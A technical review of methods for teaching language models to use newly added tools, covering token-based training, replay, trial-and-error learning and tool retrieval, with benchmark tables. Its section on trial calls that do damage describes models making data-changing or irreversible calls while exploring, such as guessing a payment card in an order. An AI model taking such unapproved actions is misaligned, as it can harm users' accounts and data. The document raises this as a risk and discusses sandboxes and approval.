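In *GenTool*, He, Neville and colleagues (2025) trained models on how to respond when a better tool appears, rather than on more unrelated tools. Suppose the borrower in the library example wants two more weeks. In one training example, no suitable tool is available, and the model should answer directly. In another, the only tool is a weak one that always adds seven days, and the model should use it. In a third, `renew_loan` appears next to the weak tool, and the model should prefer `renew_loan`. Before each call, the model also writes out a ranking of the available tools.

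The dataset has about 33,000 examples and 1,633 tools. GPT-4o generated the weak tools and most of the requests. After training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 90.2% of test cases, compared with 40.5% before training and 75.9% for GPT-4o.

The method's advantage mostly disappeared when both the request and the tool were new. He and colleagues compared the method with training on only one example from each pair. When the request had appeared in training with a different set of tools, the full method did 18.4 points better on average on unseen tools. When the request was also new, the advantage was only 2.8 points. The second case is closer to what a company faces when it adds an API. The full method also had twice as many examples, so even the 2.8 points may not come from the pairing.

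Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model worse at choosing tools. In one of the study's baselines, Mistral 7B chose the right tool 45.3% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 18.3% of the time after fine-tuning on the 800 original requests, each with a single correct tool. Its calls were almost always well formed, so the drop came from choosing the wrong tool.

### Large open-weight models and MiniMax's failed theory

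Developers of large open-weight models build similar data on a bigger scale. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. For V3.2, DeepSeek had a model build 1,827 small environments, each with its own tools and automatic checks, and kept only tasks the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline that starts with only the name of a domain, such as flight booking. Software identifies which tools produce the values that other tools need, then creates tasks by following these links, so no task can depend on a tool that doesn't exist. For a second set of data, a language model simulates the tools because real MCP servers were too slow and unstable. It first checks each call for missing, invented or wrongly typed arguments, which would catch the kind of invented field that Claude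 added to Pi's edit tool.

These models differ from their predecessors in size, compute and much else, so their results can't show how much the variety of tools contributed. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), written by a member of the team that trained the M2 model, describes an attempt that relied mainly on variety. The team began with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, and expected that adding a greater number and variety of tools would teach the model to use unseen ones. Benchmark scores rose to a respectable level, but performance "would plummet" when the team ran the model in a different harness.

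The developer concluded that the system prompt, the user's request, the files and other surroundings, and the tools' responses can all differ from those in training, as can the list of tools. It therefore built training data that varied all of these, and reports that M2 then did better than expected in harnesses the team had hardly considered. The account gives no figures for the failure or the recovery, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

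The SynthAPI study used the same harness and prompt in training and in every test, so a model that depended heavily on them would still have scored well. Retesting all 849 trained models in a second harness would be expensive, but retesting a handful would be enough to find out whether scores drop less for the models trained on 64 apps than for those trained on eight.

MiniMax has since varied the harness during RL as well. *Forge* (2026) describes a system that can train a model inside any agent harness, which MiniMax used for the later M2.5 model. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), scores rose on all eleven benchmarks tracked from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7, and the largest gains were in areas where the team had added new kinds of task. M2.7 reached 46.3% on Toolathlon.

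## Adding a tool by training a few parameters: ToolkenGPT, ToolGen and adapters

Broad training of this kind prepares a model for tools that don't exist yet. But a library that has just written `renew_loan` knows which tool it wants the model to use, so it could train a few parameters for that tool and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### One vector per tool

To choose its next token, a language model compares a vector h, which summarises the text so far, with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, add one more vector for each tool. The new vocabulary item is a tool token, and the model calls the tool by producing it. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens are

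P(next token | text so far) = softmax([W_ν ; W_τ] · h).

W_ν has one row for each ordinary token, W_τ has one row for each tool, and the semicolon stacks the two. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Training adjusts only W_τ, so the original model stays frozen.

Suppose the model has written "The area is" and h = (1, 2). (The numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries.)

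| Candidate | Its vector | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "about" | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| "2" | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |
| Tool token for `square` | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |

The tool token scores highest, so the harness switches to a second prompt that contains only example calls to `square`, and the model writes the argument, 16. The harness calculates 256 and inserts it, and the model continues with "square feet".

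A new tool called `power` adds a row to the table. If its score here is 0, the probability of `square` falls only from 67% to 64%. If its vector is badly trained and scores 4, `square` drops to 24% and the model calls the wrong tool. The developers therefore still need to retest the old tools, but they can undo the addition completely by deleting the row.

### What ToolkenGPT needs for a new tool

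The training takes very little compute. In a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each tool adds 4,096 parameters, about 8 kilobytes. Hao and colleagues trained the tokens for 13 arithmetic tools in two minutes on one consumer GPU, using about as much memory as running the model. Fine-tuning with LoRA took 40 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs and was somewhat more accurate, at 62% against 55% on questions that need one calculation.

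With a larger LLaMA model, ToolkenGPT answered 73% of these questions correctly. The same model scored 57% when its prompt contained the list of tools and a few worked examples. In another test, with only four tools, ToolkenGPT scored 33% and prompting scored 32%. The comparison with prompting is dated, however, because LLaMA's prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens. In a test with 234 database tools, descriptions and examples for about 30 of them filled the prompt.

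Examples can also teach a model something a description leaves out. In a household simulator with 58 actions and objects, the models that relied on prompts told the character to sit at a desk. The simulator rejected this because its "sit" command means "sit on" and a desk isn't a seat. ToolkenGPT had learned from its training examples to choose a chair. It completed 68% of the tasks, compared with 38% for the best other method.

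The main cost is in the examples. With 30 of the database tools, accuracy depended heavily on how many examples each tool had and where they came from:

| Examples per tool | Written by ChatGPT | From the dataset's own training questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 56% |
| 20 | 46% | 90% |
| 40 | 52% | 95% |

Training on ten examples in the style of the test worked better than training on 40 from ChatGPT. This is a problem for a new custom API, because it has no user requests yet and its developers would have to start with synthetic ones.

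Without examples, the tool's vector contains no information about when to use the tool. Hao and colleagues call their tools "plug-and-play" but note that this doesn't mean zero-shot learning.

### ToolGen's 47,000 tokens

In *ToolGen*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to 46,985 APIs from the ToolBench project. Unlike Hao and colleagues, they fine-tuned all the weights of their model, Llama 3 8B. It first learned to produce each API's token from its documentation, then to produce the right tokens for about 200,000 requests, and finally to carry out whole tasks.

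After training, the model writes a short thought and a tool token. The harness then adds that tool's documentation to the prompt, and the model fills in the arguments. The model therefore relies on its weights to choose the tool, but has the schema in its prompt when it writes the call.

ToolGen was much better than a conventional retriever at finding the right API. On a ranking score where 100 is perfect, it reached 91.5 for single-tool requests, while the retriever from *ToolLLM* reached 75.0. But it completed only slightly more whole tasks, 53.3% compared with 51.6% for a Llama 3 model that was trained on ToolBench the way ToolLLaMA was and used the retriever.

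The harness restricts the model to existing tool tokens, so if the right tool has no token, the model has to pick a wrong one. *LoSemB* (2025), a paper on finding newly added tools, points out that to add a tool, developers must create a token and fine-tune the model on the tool's documentation. Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toolscaler*, object that the vocabulary also grows with the catalogue. That seems the smaller problem, because 46,985 tokens add about 190 million parameters to the output layer, roughly 2% of the model's size.

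Documentation alone may not be enough to teach a new token. When Wang and colleagues left out the training on requests, the score for the top-ranked API fell from 87.7 to 10.2. Leaving out the training on documentation lowered it only to 84.0. But leaving out the training on requests is a harsher test than adding one tool to a finished model, because the finished model has already learned from thousands of other tools how requests relate to documentation.

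### Finding a tool without knowing what it does

A model can learn which token goes with which request and still know very little about the tool. In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) trained several models with ToolGen's first two stages, then asked them multiple-choice and yes/no questions about tools identified only by their tokens. They also wrote 500 requests that were shorter and vaguer than ToolBench's, as real users' requests tend to be.

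Trained with ToolGen's original recipe, Gemma 3 4B had a correct tool among its top 50 candidates for 95.7% of ToolBench's single-tool requests, but for 43.8% of the realistic requests. A general-purpose OpenAI embedding model, which matches texts by meaning and had no training on the catalogue, reached 55.6% on the realistic requests. Gemma answered 31.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and exactly half of the yes/no questions.

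Gemma had scored 55.4% on the multiple-choice questions after training on the documentation, but the subsequent training on requests removed most of that knowledge. Hathidara and colleagues repeated this second stage with realistic requests to test whether the style of the data had caused the loss. The share of realistic requests for which a correct tool ranked in the top 50 doubled to 87.8%, but the multiple-choice score fell further, to 26.0%.

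The loss isn't inevitable. When each tool had a single token, Qwen3.5 4B, a model of the same size, correctly answered 62% to 73% of the multiple-choice questions after both stages, and Gemma 3 12B answered 66% to 76%. In a version of the recipe with more varied exercises, the small Gemma model scored 41.7% with LoRA, compared with 29.8% after full fine-tuning. The public documentation may have been in all these models' pretraining data, so they could know less about a private API.

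This limitation matters less when ToolGen fills in a tool's arguments, because the model has been given the documentation by then. It matters more when the model has to infer which tool would help with a request worded in an unfamiliar way. A developer who adds a token should therefore test it with requests from a different source than the training examples.

### TInR's seen and unseen tools

*TInR* comes closer to testing a newly added tool. Its model, TInR-U, is based on Qwen2.5 7B and learns to produce a tool's token from its documentation and the documentation from the token. It then trains on worked examples of reasoning and finally with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of requests for which every call was exactly right:

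| Method | Seen tools | Unseen tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TInR-U | 74.1 | 57.2 | 16.8 |
| ToolGen's method | 71.9 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| Retriever with the *ToolRL* model | 61.1 | 51.7 | 9.4 |
| Retriever with Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 48.5 | 9.9 |

"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere. The original training data contained no requests for the unseen tools, but these tools apparently still had tokens, and the model trained on their documentation and on machine-written requests for them. The test therefore resembles adding a tool with synthetic examples.

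The unseen tools were probably harder as well. Qwen3 8B, which had no special training on these tools, scored about 10 points lower on the unseen ones. The lack of original requests could account for the remaining 6 or 7 points of the larger gaps. This estimate is rough because there were only 185 requests for seen tools. Even so, the two methods with tool tokens scored highest on unseen tools too.

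They also work fairly well when a known tool changes. In a test where GPT-5 altered the names or descriptions of tools and parameters, TInR-U's overall accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%. Like ToolGen, it reads the current documentation after choosing a token. If the library renamed `days`, the token for `renew_loan` would still be valid, and the new name would be in the prompt when the model wrote the arguments. When TInR-U had to write the whole call without reading the documentation, it scored 43.4%, even with unaltered tools.

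The benefit of this training is speed. TInR-U handled about nine requests a minute regardless of catalogue size, while the *ToolRL* model handled two to five with 200 to 500 tools in its prompt.

### Computing the vector from a description

ToolkenGPT learns a tool's vector from examples. *Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from the tool's description instead, so a new tool needs no training of its own.

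The language model stays frozen, and the researchers train three small networks around it. One decides at each step whether to call a tool. Another converts the model's internal summary of the request into a vector V_Q, and the third does the same for a tool's name and description to give V_T. The score for each tool is

score = V_Q · V_T,

and the tool with the highest score wins. To add `renew_loan`, the developers would run its description through the model once and store the result. They would also need a few example calls for the prompt that fills in the arguments.

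Wu and colleagues tested the method on 1,836 tools, each of which looks up one kind of fact in a knowledge base. The training data covered 999 of them. These are the percentages of questions for which Llama 2 7B chose the right tool:

| Method | Seen tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-Tools | 35.1 | 10.4 |

Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so the method generalises to unseen tools, but it still chooses the wrong one nine times out of ten. The right tool was among its top five for 33.7% of the questions, which suggests that it often finds the right kind of tool but can't tell similar ones apart.

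The only other method in this test was ToolkenGPT, which can't choose an untrained tool except by chance. Wu and colleagues report no result for an ordinary retriever, so it is unclear whether a frozen model's internal vectors are any better for choosing untrained tools than those from a standard embedding model.

### An adapter for each family of tools

A LoRA adapter can change how the model writes a call as well as which tool it chooses. The library could train separate adapters for loans, reservations and fines. A rank-32 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 64 times as many parameters as a ToolkenGPT vector, and an adapter normally covers many matrices.

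Separate adapters prevent one kind of forgetting, because training the adapter for fines doesn't alter the one for loans. In Reddy B and colleagues' student project, one adapter learned all the blocks of APIs in turn, and a separate adapter for each block would have avoided the losses.

But the harness would then have to choose an adapter before the model chooses a tool. If a borrower wants to renew a book and pay a fine, the harness has to switch adapters halfway through or combine them. The wrong adapter could make the model perform worse than it would without one. Adding a tool to an existing family also means retraining that family's adapter, so its other tools need retesting.

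A second network, called a hypernetwork, could read a tool's schema and output an adapter's matrices in one pass, without needing new examples for that tool. Developers would first have to train the hypernetwork on many other tools. Chain-of-Tools does something similar on a small scale by turning a description into one vector. Generating a whole adapter is harder because even one matrix can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. A bad adapter could also affect everything the model writes, while a bad vector affects only the choice of tool.

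### Continued training with replay

Developers can also keep training the same model on each new set of tools, mixing in some examples from earlier tools. The best measurements of how much this replay helps come from *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which used 50 public APIs and about 140 training examples for each. ChatGPT produced the examples by trying out the APIs. The prompts contained no documentation, so the model had to remember every tool.

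They divided the APIs into four batches and trained a Llama 2 model on one batch after another. In the version with replay, each round also included 10% of the examples for every earlier API, or about 14 per API. The table shows the percentage of correct calls:

| APIs | Just after learning them, no replay | After round 4, no replay | After round 4, with replay | All batches learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
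| Batch 1 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| Batch 2 | 87.7 | 38.5 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Batch 3 | 68.9 | 25.0 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| Batch 4 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| All | – | 34.7 | 72.8 | 74.1 |

Without replay, the model's accuracy on the first batch of tools fell to 1.7% after one more round of training. Replay kept its overall accuracy almost as high as if it had learned all the tools together. Each round's training mix also included 2,000 general examples, and scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

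Even with replay, accuracy on the first batch, which held the oldest tools, fell by about 5 points a round, from 80.6% to 76.1%, 70.6% and 65.0%. The average obscures this decline. The second batch showed no such decline, so older tools don't always get worse, but a company that updates its model every quarter should monitor its oldest tools closely. It could replay more examples of any tool whose accuracy starts to fall.

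Replay adds little computation. Adding one API to a library of 39 would take 140 new examples, 546 old ones and, following the same recipe, 2,000 general ones. At 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take a seven-billion-parameter model about five minutes on the GPU assumed earlier. With 999 existing APIs, it would take less than half an hour. The library's maintainers do have to store the old examples, though, and correct them when an API changes, or replay would keep training the model on the old interface.

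### What each method requires

The methods differ most in how much of the model they change, which in turn determines how much the developers have to retest:

| Method | Needed for a new tool | Training and memory | What to retest | A tool with no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | Perhaps 20 to 40 examples, more if synthetic | One vector; minutes on one GPU | Whether the new token takes calls from old tools | Has no usable token |
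| ToolGen and TInR-U | Documentation and example requests | All the weights; several large GPUs | Every tool | Has no token |
| Chain-of-Tools | A description and a few example calls | None for the new tool | Whether the new vector takes calls from old tools | Chosen correctly 10% of the time in the one test |
| Adapter per family | Examples for the new tool and the rest of its family | A small file; less memory than full fine-tuning | That family, and the choice of adapter | Depends on a schema in the prompt |
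| Continued training with replay | About 140 examples, plus some for every old tool | The model's weights; minutes per pass | Every tool, especially the oldest | Depends on a schema in the prompt |

If the starting model already reads schemas well, freezing it also preserves that ability, so the model can call `renew_loan` from a schema in the prompt on the tool's first day. Once borrowers have sent a few dozen real requests, the library can use them to train a token or an adapter, and can remove either one if the results get worse. ToolGen's full fine-tuning makes this harder because it may damage the model's ability to read an unfamiliar schema.

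## Learning a new tool by trying it: ToolMaster

A model that reads schemas well still depends on what their writers included, and documentation for custom APIs is often incomplete. Suppose the library's schema for `renew_loan` describes `loan_id` only as a string. A borrower gives the number on her receipt, L-2047, and the model copies it into the call. The call fits the schema but fails because the API requires an internal number, such as 88213, which `list_loans`, another tool, returns. The schema also doesn't specify whether `days` counts from today or from the old due date. If the model guesses wrong, the call sets the wrong due date without causing an error.

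A developer with a test account could settle both points in a few calls. A model that habitually tries tools first can do the same. It learns about the tool from the results in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

### Training a model to make trial calls

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolMaster in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. They trained models to call some of the tools first to see how they behave, then solve the task, correcting mistakes along the way.

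Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on solutions to 1,500 ToolBench requests. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote these solutions and was instructed to try the tools with sample inputs before starting the main task. Gao and colleagues kept only solutions that fulfilled the request and contained a plan, at least one trial and a check of the results.

ToolMaster then trains the model with GRPO on 800 requests, with four attempts at each. An attempt earns one point for the right format and one if another model judges the request solved. Trials earn no points themselves, so the training doesn't reward trials that don't help. The prompt in training and testing includes an instruction to plan but doesn't mention trials, so the model's habit of making them must come from its weights.

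### Results on new tools

The researchers tested ToolMaster on two benchmarks outside ToolBench. TMDB uses the API of a film database, and ToolHop has questions that chain together several of more than 3,000 tools. FTRL, in the table below, is another GRPO method. The success rates, in per cent:

| Starting model | Training | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| | SFT on DeepSeek's ordinary solutions | 65.0 | 27.4 |
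| | ToolLLaMA's method | 68.0 | 34.0 |
| | ToolRL | 67.0 | 32.5 |
| | ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| | SFT on DeepSeek's ordinary solutions | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| | FTRL | 81.0 | 40.3 |
| | ToolMaster | 82.0 | 45.0 |

ToolMaster did best with both models, but the newer one, Qwen3-8B, gained much less on the two outside benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 17 and 21 points on them, about as much as the 23 points it gained on StableToolBench, whose tools and requests come from the same source as the training data. Qwen3-8B gained 19 points on StableToolBench but only 3 and 6 on the outside benchmarks, so much of what it learned was apparently specific to ToolBench. The TMDB scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 requests, so a gain of 3 points could be chance.

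Gao and colleagues also sorted ToolHop's tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembles that of a training tool. ToolMaster called the necessary tools successfully more often than a model trained on ordinary solutions without trials. This held in all three groups, and the improvement was largest for the least and most similar tools. ToolMaster's advantage on whole questions was larger when at least one tool was unfamiliar than when all were familiar. The model trained without trials also favoured tools that resembled its training tools, even when a question needed others, while ToolMaster used all three groups about equally.

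Trials help even with familiar tools because this measure of similarity mostly reflects a tool's subject, and a tool on a familiar subject can still have an interface that the model needs to discover. For example, a genealogy tool and an API for historical figures have a high similarity score of 0.86, although the first requires a family relationship as an argument and the second has no such parameter.

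### What the trials add

To find out how much the trials contribute, Gao and colleagues removed them from the training data and retested Qwen2.5-7B on StableToolBench:

| Training | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 43.4 |
| SFT without the trial phase | 55.4 |
| SFT with it | 59.7 |
| SFT on ordinary solutions, then GRPO | 61.5 |
| ToolMaster | 66.4 |

The trials add about 4 points after SFT. After GRPO the difference is about 5 points, but the model trained without trials also had no self-correction in its SFT data. Most of ToolMaster's 23-point gain over the starting model therefore comes from ordinary training on tool use.

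ToolMaster makes an average of 5.8 calls per request on this benchmark, compared with 2.7 for the starting model. The extra calls aren't all trials, because the model also makes more calls after other kinds of training, averaging 5.2 after SFT on ordinary solutions and 5.6 after training by ToolLLaMA's method.

### ToolCompass: trying the right tools

A model that tries tools freely can waste many calls. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ToolCompass*, using AppWorld's simulated apps. They trained Qwen3.5 models on 90 tasks that don't involve the Amazon or Gmail apps, then tested them on 417 tasks that do.

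With ordinary GRPO, the model often tried several unrelated tools before it found a useful one. Fang and colleagues looked at its internal representations of tool calls, the lists of numbers it computes while writing them. Calls to the same app had similar representations even when they did different things, but a product search on Amazon and a song search on Spotify had very different ones. Experience with one app's search tool therefore did little to help the model find another's.

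ToolCompass adds a second loss to GRPO to group the calls by function. A language model first sorts the APIs into 14 functions, such as searching a list, deleting something or transferring money. During training, a small network converts the representation of each call into a vector z of length 1. Each function k has a reference vector μₖ, a running average of the vectors for its calls. For a call with function c, the main part of the added loss is

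loss = −log [exp(μ_c · z / τ) / Σₖ exp(μₖ · z / τ)],

where τ is 0.4. Suppose there are only two functions, searching and deleting, and a search call has a similarity μ · z of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the call were equally similar to both, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pulls all search calls together, whichever app they belong to, and another term pushes the different functions apart. The small network and the reference vectors aren't needed after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

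The AppWorld success rates, in per cent:

| Training | 4B, familiar apps | 4B, new apps | 9B, familiar apps | 9B, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| ToolMaster | 60.1 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 70.0 |

ToolCompass scored 8 and 9 points higher than GRPO with new apps. It also improved results with familiar apps, so the gap between familiar and new apps narrowed slightly for the 9B model and widened for the 4B model.

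MatchTIR, which rewards calls that match a reference solution, did better than GRPO on familiar apps but worse on new ones. On the new apps it made 21 calls per task, compared with 32 for GRPO and 27 for ToolCompass. According to a language model that classified the calls, ToolCompass made slightly more useful trials than GRPO (12.6 against 10.5 per task) and far fewer useless ones (4.1 against 12.8). A penalty on the number of calls would not distinguish useful trials from useless ones.

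ToolMaster looks weaker in the table, where it beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points on new apps. On FTRL, a second benchmark from the makers of the FTRL training method, it scored 6 to 12 points below GRPO on questions that need new tools, though there were only 32 of them. Fang and colleagues ran ToolMaster as a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less. AppWorld also lets the model look up detailed documentation for every API, which leaves less to discover by trial. GRPO alone already taught the model to make about ten useful trials per task.

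It is less certain that ToolCompass works by transferring experience between tools with the same function. In another experiment on FTRL, Fang and colleagues left three functions out of the training data. ToolCompass still beat GRPO on questions that needed them, by 60.4 to 56.7 on a score that combines accuracy and completeness. No training tool shared those functions, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else.

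The comparison leaves out the starting models, which solved only about 15% and 26% of these 417 tasks in Szot and colleagues' harness. With 90 training tasks, ToolCompass comes fairly close to the results of training on the full SynthAPI dataset, but those 90 tasks come from AppWorld, so the models were trained in the same environment they were tested in.

### OpaqueToolsBench: tools without useful documentation

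*OpaqueToolsBench* covers harder cases, in which the model has to discover what a tool does. Some tools have simple behaviour that nobody has written down. Others, such as search engines, are so complex that even their makers can't describe exactly when they work well.

The benchmark's researchers also propose ToolObserver, a method that needs no fine-tuning. A model attempts a task with whatever documentation exists. An editor, which can be the same model, then reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the documentation, and the process repeats.

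ToolObserver works well for simple functions. In one test, the prompt described what each function does but omitted its parameters and replaced its name with a generic one. The models at first called the functions without arguments and scored zero. After ToolObserver rewrote the documentation, accuracy reached 86%, compared with 95% with the true documentation. When the prompt contained only the generic names, GPT-5 reached 80%. An earlier method, Play2Prompt, which tests each tool separately before the task, reached 44% and used 7.5 times as many tokens. ToolObserver needed between two and four rounds on average.

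The results for complex tools are weaker. In the chess tests, each tool suggests a move, and the score is how often GPT-5 chose the best tool. In the search tests, the score is the percentage of questions GPT-5 answered correctly.

| Tools | Original documentation | After ToolObserver | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chess tools, each for one phase of the game | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
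| Three chess tools of different strength | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine search tools for different subjects | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| The same nine and a general search tool | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

Some of the new descriptions were also wrong. One chess tool plays strong moves in the opening and random moves afterwards, but ToolObserver's description recommends it "especially" for endgames. With the three tools of different strength, the right advice is always to use the strongest, but the descriptions recommend the weakest for decisive attacks and the strongest for steady defence. The result of a chess sequence depends on the position and the opponent as well as the tool, so it is easy to draw false conclusions from a limited number of games. A false description could do more harm than a blank one, because later users of the tool would trust it.

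### Trying tools or taking more steps

ToolMaster's trials also lengthen the interaction, and the extra steps alone might explain the improvement. Gao and colleagues' example doesn't settle this. The question is how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. ToolMaster first tries a tool that extracts first names, then finds the sibling, Tom Hood, and correctly answers one. A model trained with ToolRL fails because it invents a parameter for the family-relationship tools and then searches for the wrong things. But ToolMaster never tried those tools in advance and called one correctly the first time. Its first trial also returned "Lori", which it needed for the answer anyway.

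On StableToolBench, ToolLLaMA's method led to nearly as many calls as ToolMaster's (5.6 against 5.8), but it succeeded on 52.9% of requests, compared with 66.4% for ToolMaster. Making more calls is therefore not enough to match ToolMaster's success rate, though the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the trials.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, ran a cleaner test without changing any weights. Their model tries the tools before any task begins and stores the calls and responses. At each step of a later task, the harness adds at most three relevant stored responses to the prompt. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 37.0% to 43.3%, averaged over three runs.

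They then varied the text the harness added while keeping the length of that text the same. With the stored calls but not the responses, the model did no better than with nothing added. Including the responses raised its score by 3.6 points. Responses from unrelated tools made little difference. The benefit in this test therefore came from seeing what the relevant tools return, not from a longer prompt.

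Calling functions at random kept 83% of the improvement, so the trials don't need careful planning. But covering only half of the functions lost over a third of the improvement. A company with a new API is probably better off trying every function once than studying a few in depth.

Exploring first can also make a model less successful. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore text-based simulations of households, science experiments and crafting before attempting a task. After GRPO on tasks alone, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 68.4% of the time without exploring first and 67.4% with it. When the training also rewarded exploration, it succeeded 70.9% of the time without exploring first and 73.1% with it. In a separate test, notes from only ten steps of exploration lowered another model's success. These simulations aren't APIs, but the results suggest that telling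 a model to explore may not help if it hasn't been trained to do so.

### When a trial call does damage

The library's model can call `list_loans` any number of times, since the call changes nothing, and one call is enough to find the internal loan numbers. But to find out how `days` works, it has to extend a loan. Even a single trial payment or deletion may be impossible to undo.

ToolMaster doesn't protect against trial calls that change data. Gao and colleagues warn that a model that tends to explore may make such changes, and they recommend safeguards or a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. ToolCompass makes fewer useless calls, but its training doesn't distinguish harmless trials from dangerous ones. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, the model has to buy a pair of earphones and calls `place_order(1,1)`, guessing that the payment card and the address are both number 1. The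 call fails because the user has no such card or address, and the model then looks up the right ones. The language model that classified the calls counted this as a useful trial. If card 1 had been the user's business card, the guess could have charged the wrong account.

ToolObserver has a similar problem with a new tool, because it can repeat the same task up to ten times while it improves the documentation. For `renew_loan`, each repetition could extend the loan again.

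Mao and colleagues come closest to a solution. They run all their trials in a sandbox that resets before each of 80 sessions, and the live task involves no extra calls. The model still gets real loan numbers from the live system. When they changed every identifier in the stored responses, accuracy on file-system tasks fell by only half a point, so the model evidently learned the form of the responses rather than copying their values.

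A sandbox also helps with rate limits, which cap the number of calls in a given period. ToolMaster doesn't keep what it learns after a task ends, so it may repeat the same trial for every borrower. At the StableToolBench averages, a limit of 1,000 calls would let the untrained Qwen2.5-7B attempt about 370 requests and complete 160, while ToolMaster could attempt about 170 and complete 115. Under such a limit, ToolMaster's higher success rate doesn't make up for its extra calls. Stored responses avoid the repetition, but somebody has to collect them again whenever the API changes.

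Many companies have no sandbox for their internal APIs. Without one, the harness could allow trials only with read-only tools and require the user's approval before any call that changes something. The developers would have to document whatever those trials can't reveal, such as the date from which `days` counts. Even with a sandbox, they need to check that it behaves like the live system. If the sandbox runs last year's version of `renew_loan`, the model will learn the old rule and apply it to real loans.

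## Leaving the weights alone: tool retrieval, renaming and constrained decoding

A company with usable documentation can often fit a new tool to its model from the outside. Software can search the catalogue and show the model only the relevant schemas, rename a tool to suit the model, or block calls that break the schema. None of these methods changes the model's weights when `renew_loan` arrives. (The retrieval systems below did train a model, but only once and on other tools.)

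### Planning, searching and selecting

A catalogue of thousands of tools won't fit comfortably in a prompt, so the harness has to find the few that matter. Searching with the user's whole request works badly if it contains several tasks. When somebody wants to book a flight to New York and find a hotel there, the words about the flight interfere with the search for hotel tools. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small Qwen3 models to split the request first. The system works in three stages:

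1. The model divides the request into short substeps, such as "book a flight" and "find a hotel".
2. A keyword search called BM25 compares each substep with the tool descriptions. It counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and returns up to 15 tools.
3. The model reads those descriptions and picks one tool for the substep.

The models first learned from plans and choices written by Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, and then trained with GRPO. A selection earned 1 if it was exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. The reward for a plan depends on what the search finds with it:

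precision = matched substeps / all substeps

recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/ρᵢ

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

N is the number of tools in the reference answer, and ρᵢ is the position of the right tool in the search results for matched substep i. Each tool can match only one substep.

Suppose the model plans three substeps for the trip: booking a flight, finding a hotel and checking the weather. The search lists the right flight tool first and the right hotel tool second, and the weather substep matches nothing. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. Without the weather substep, the reward would be 0.86. The model therefore learns to leave out unnecessary substeps and to word the others so that the search finds the right tool.

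The training requests came from G3, the part of ToolBench that combines tools from one collection. A test request counts as a success only if the model picks exactly the reference set of tools. The table shows success rates in per cent. Maverick's figure is the best result from several prompting-only workflows.

| Collection | What is new | Maverick, prompted | Qwen3 8B, starting model | Qwen3 8B, trained |
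|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | Requests | 30.6 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| ToolBench G2 | About 91% of the 11,474 tools | 20.8 | 11.2 | 25.8 |
| Gorilla | Tools that load machine-learning models | 16.0 | 8.0 | 29.9 |
| CRAFT | Tools for maths, tables and pictures | 47.9 | 53.4 | 69.0 |
| TaskBench | Tools for everyday tasks, multimedia and machine learning | 80.6 | 55.3 | 72.8 |

Training improved the 8B model by 21 points on G3 and by 15 to 22 points on the four collections it hadn't trained on, so most of the gain carried over to new tools. Even the 1.7B model reached 37.6% on G3. The G3 comparison favours Qwen3 over Maverick, because Qwen3 was trained on about 20,000 requests for the same 1,419 APIs. The other four collections give a fairer comparison, and the trained model still scored higher than Maverick on three of them.

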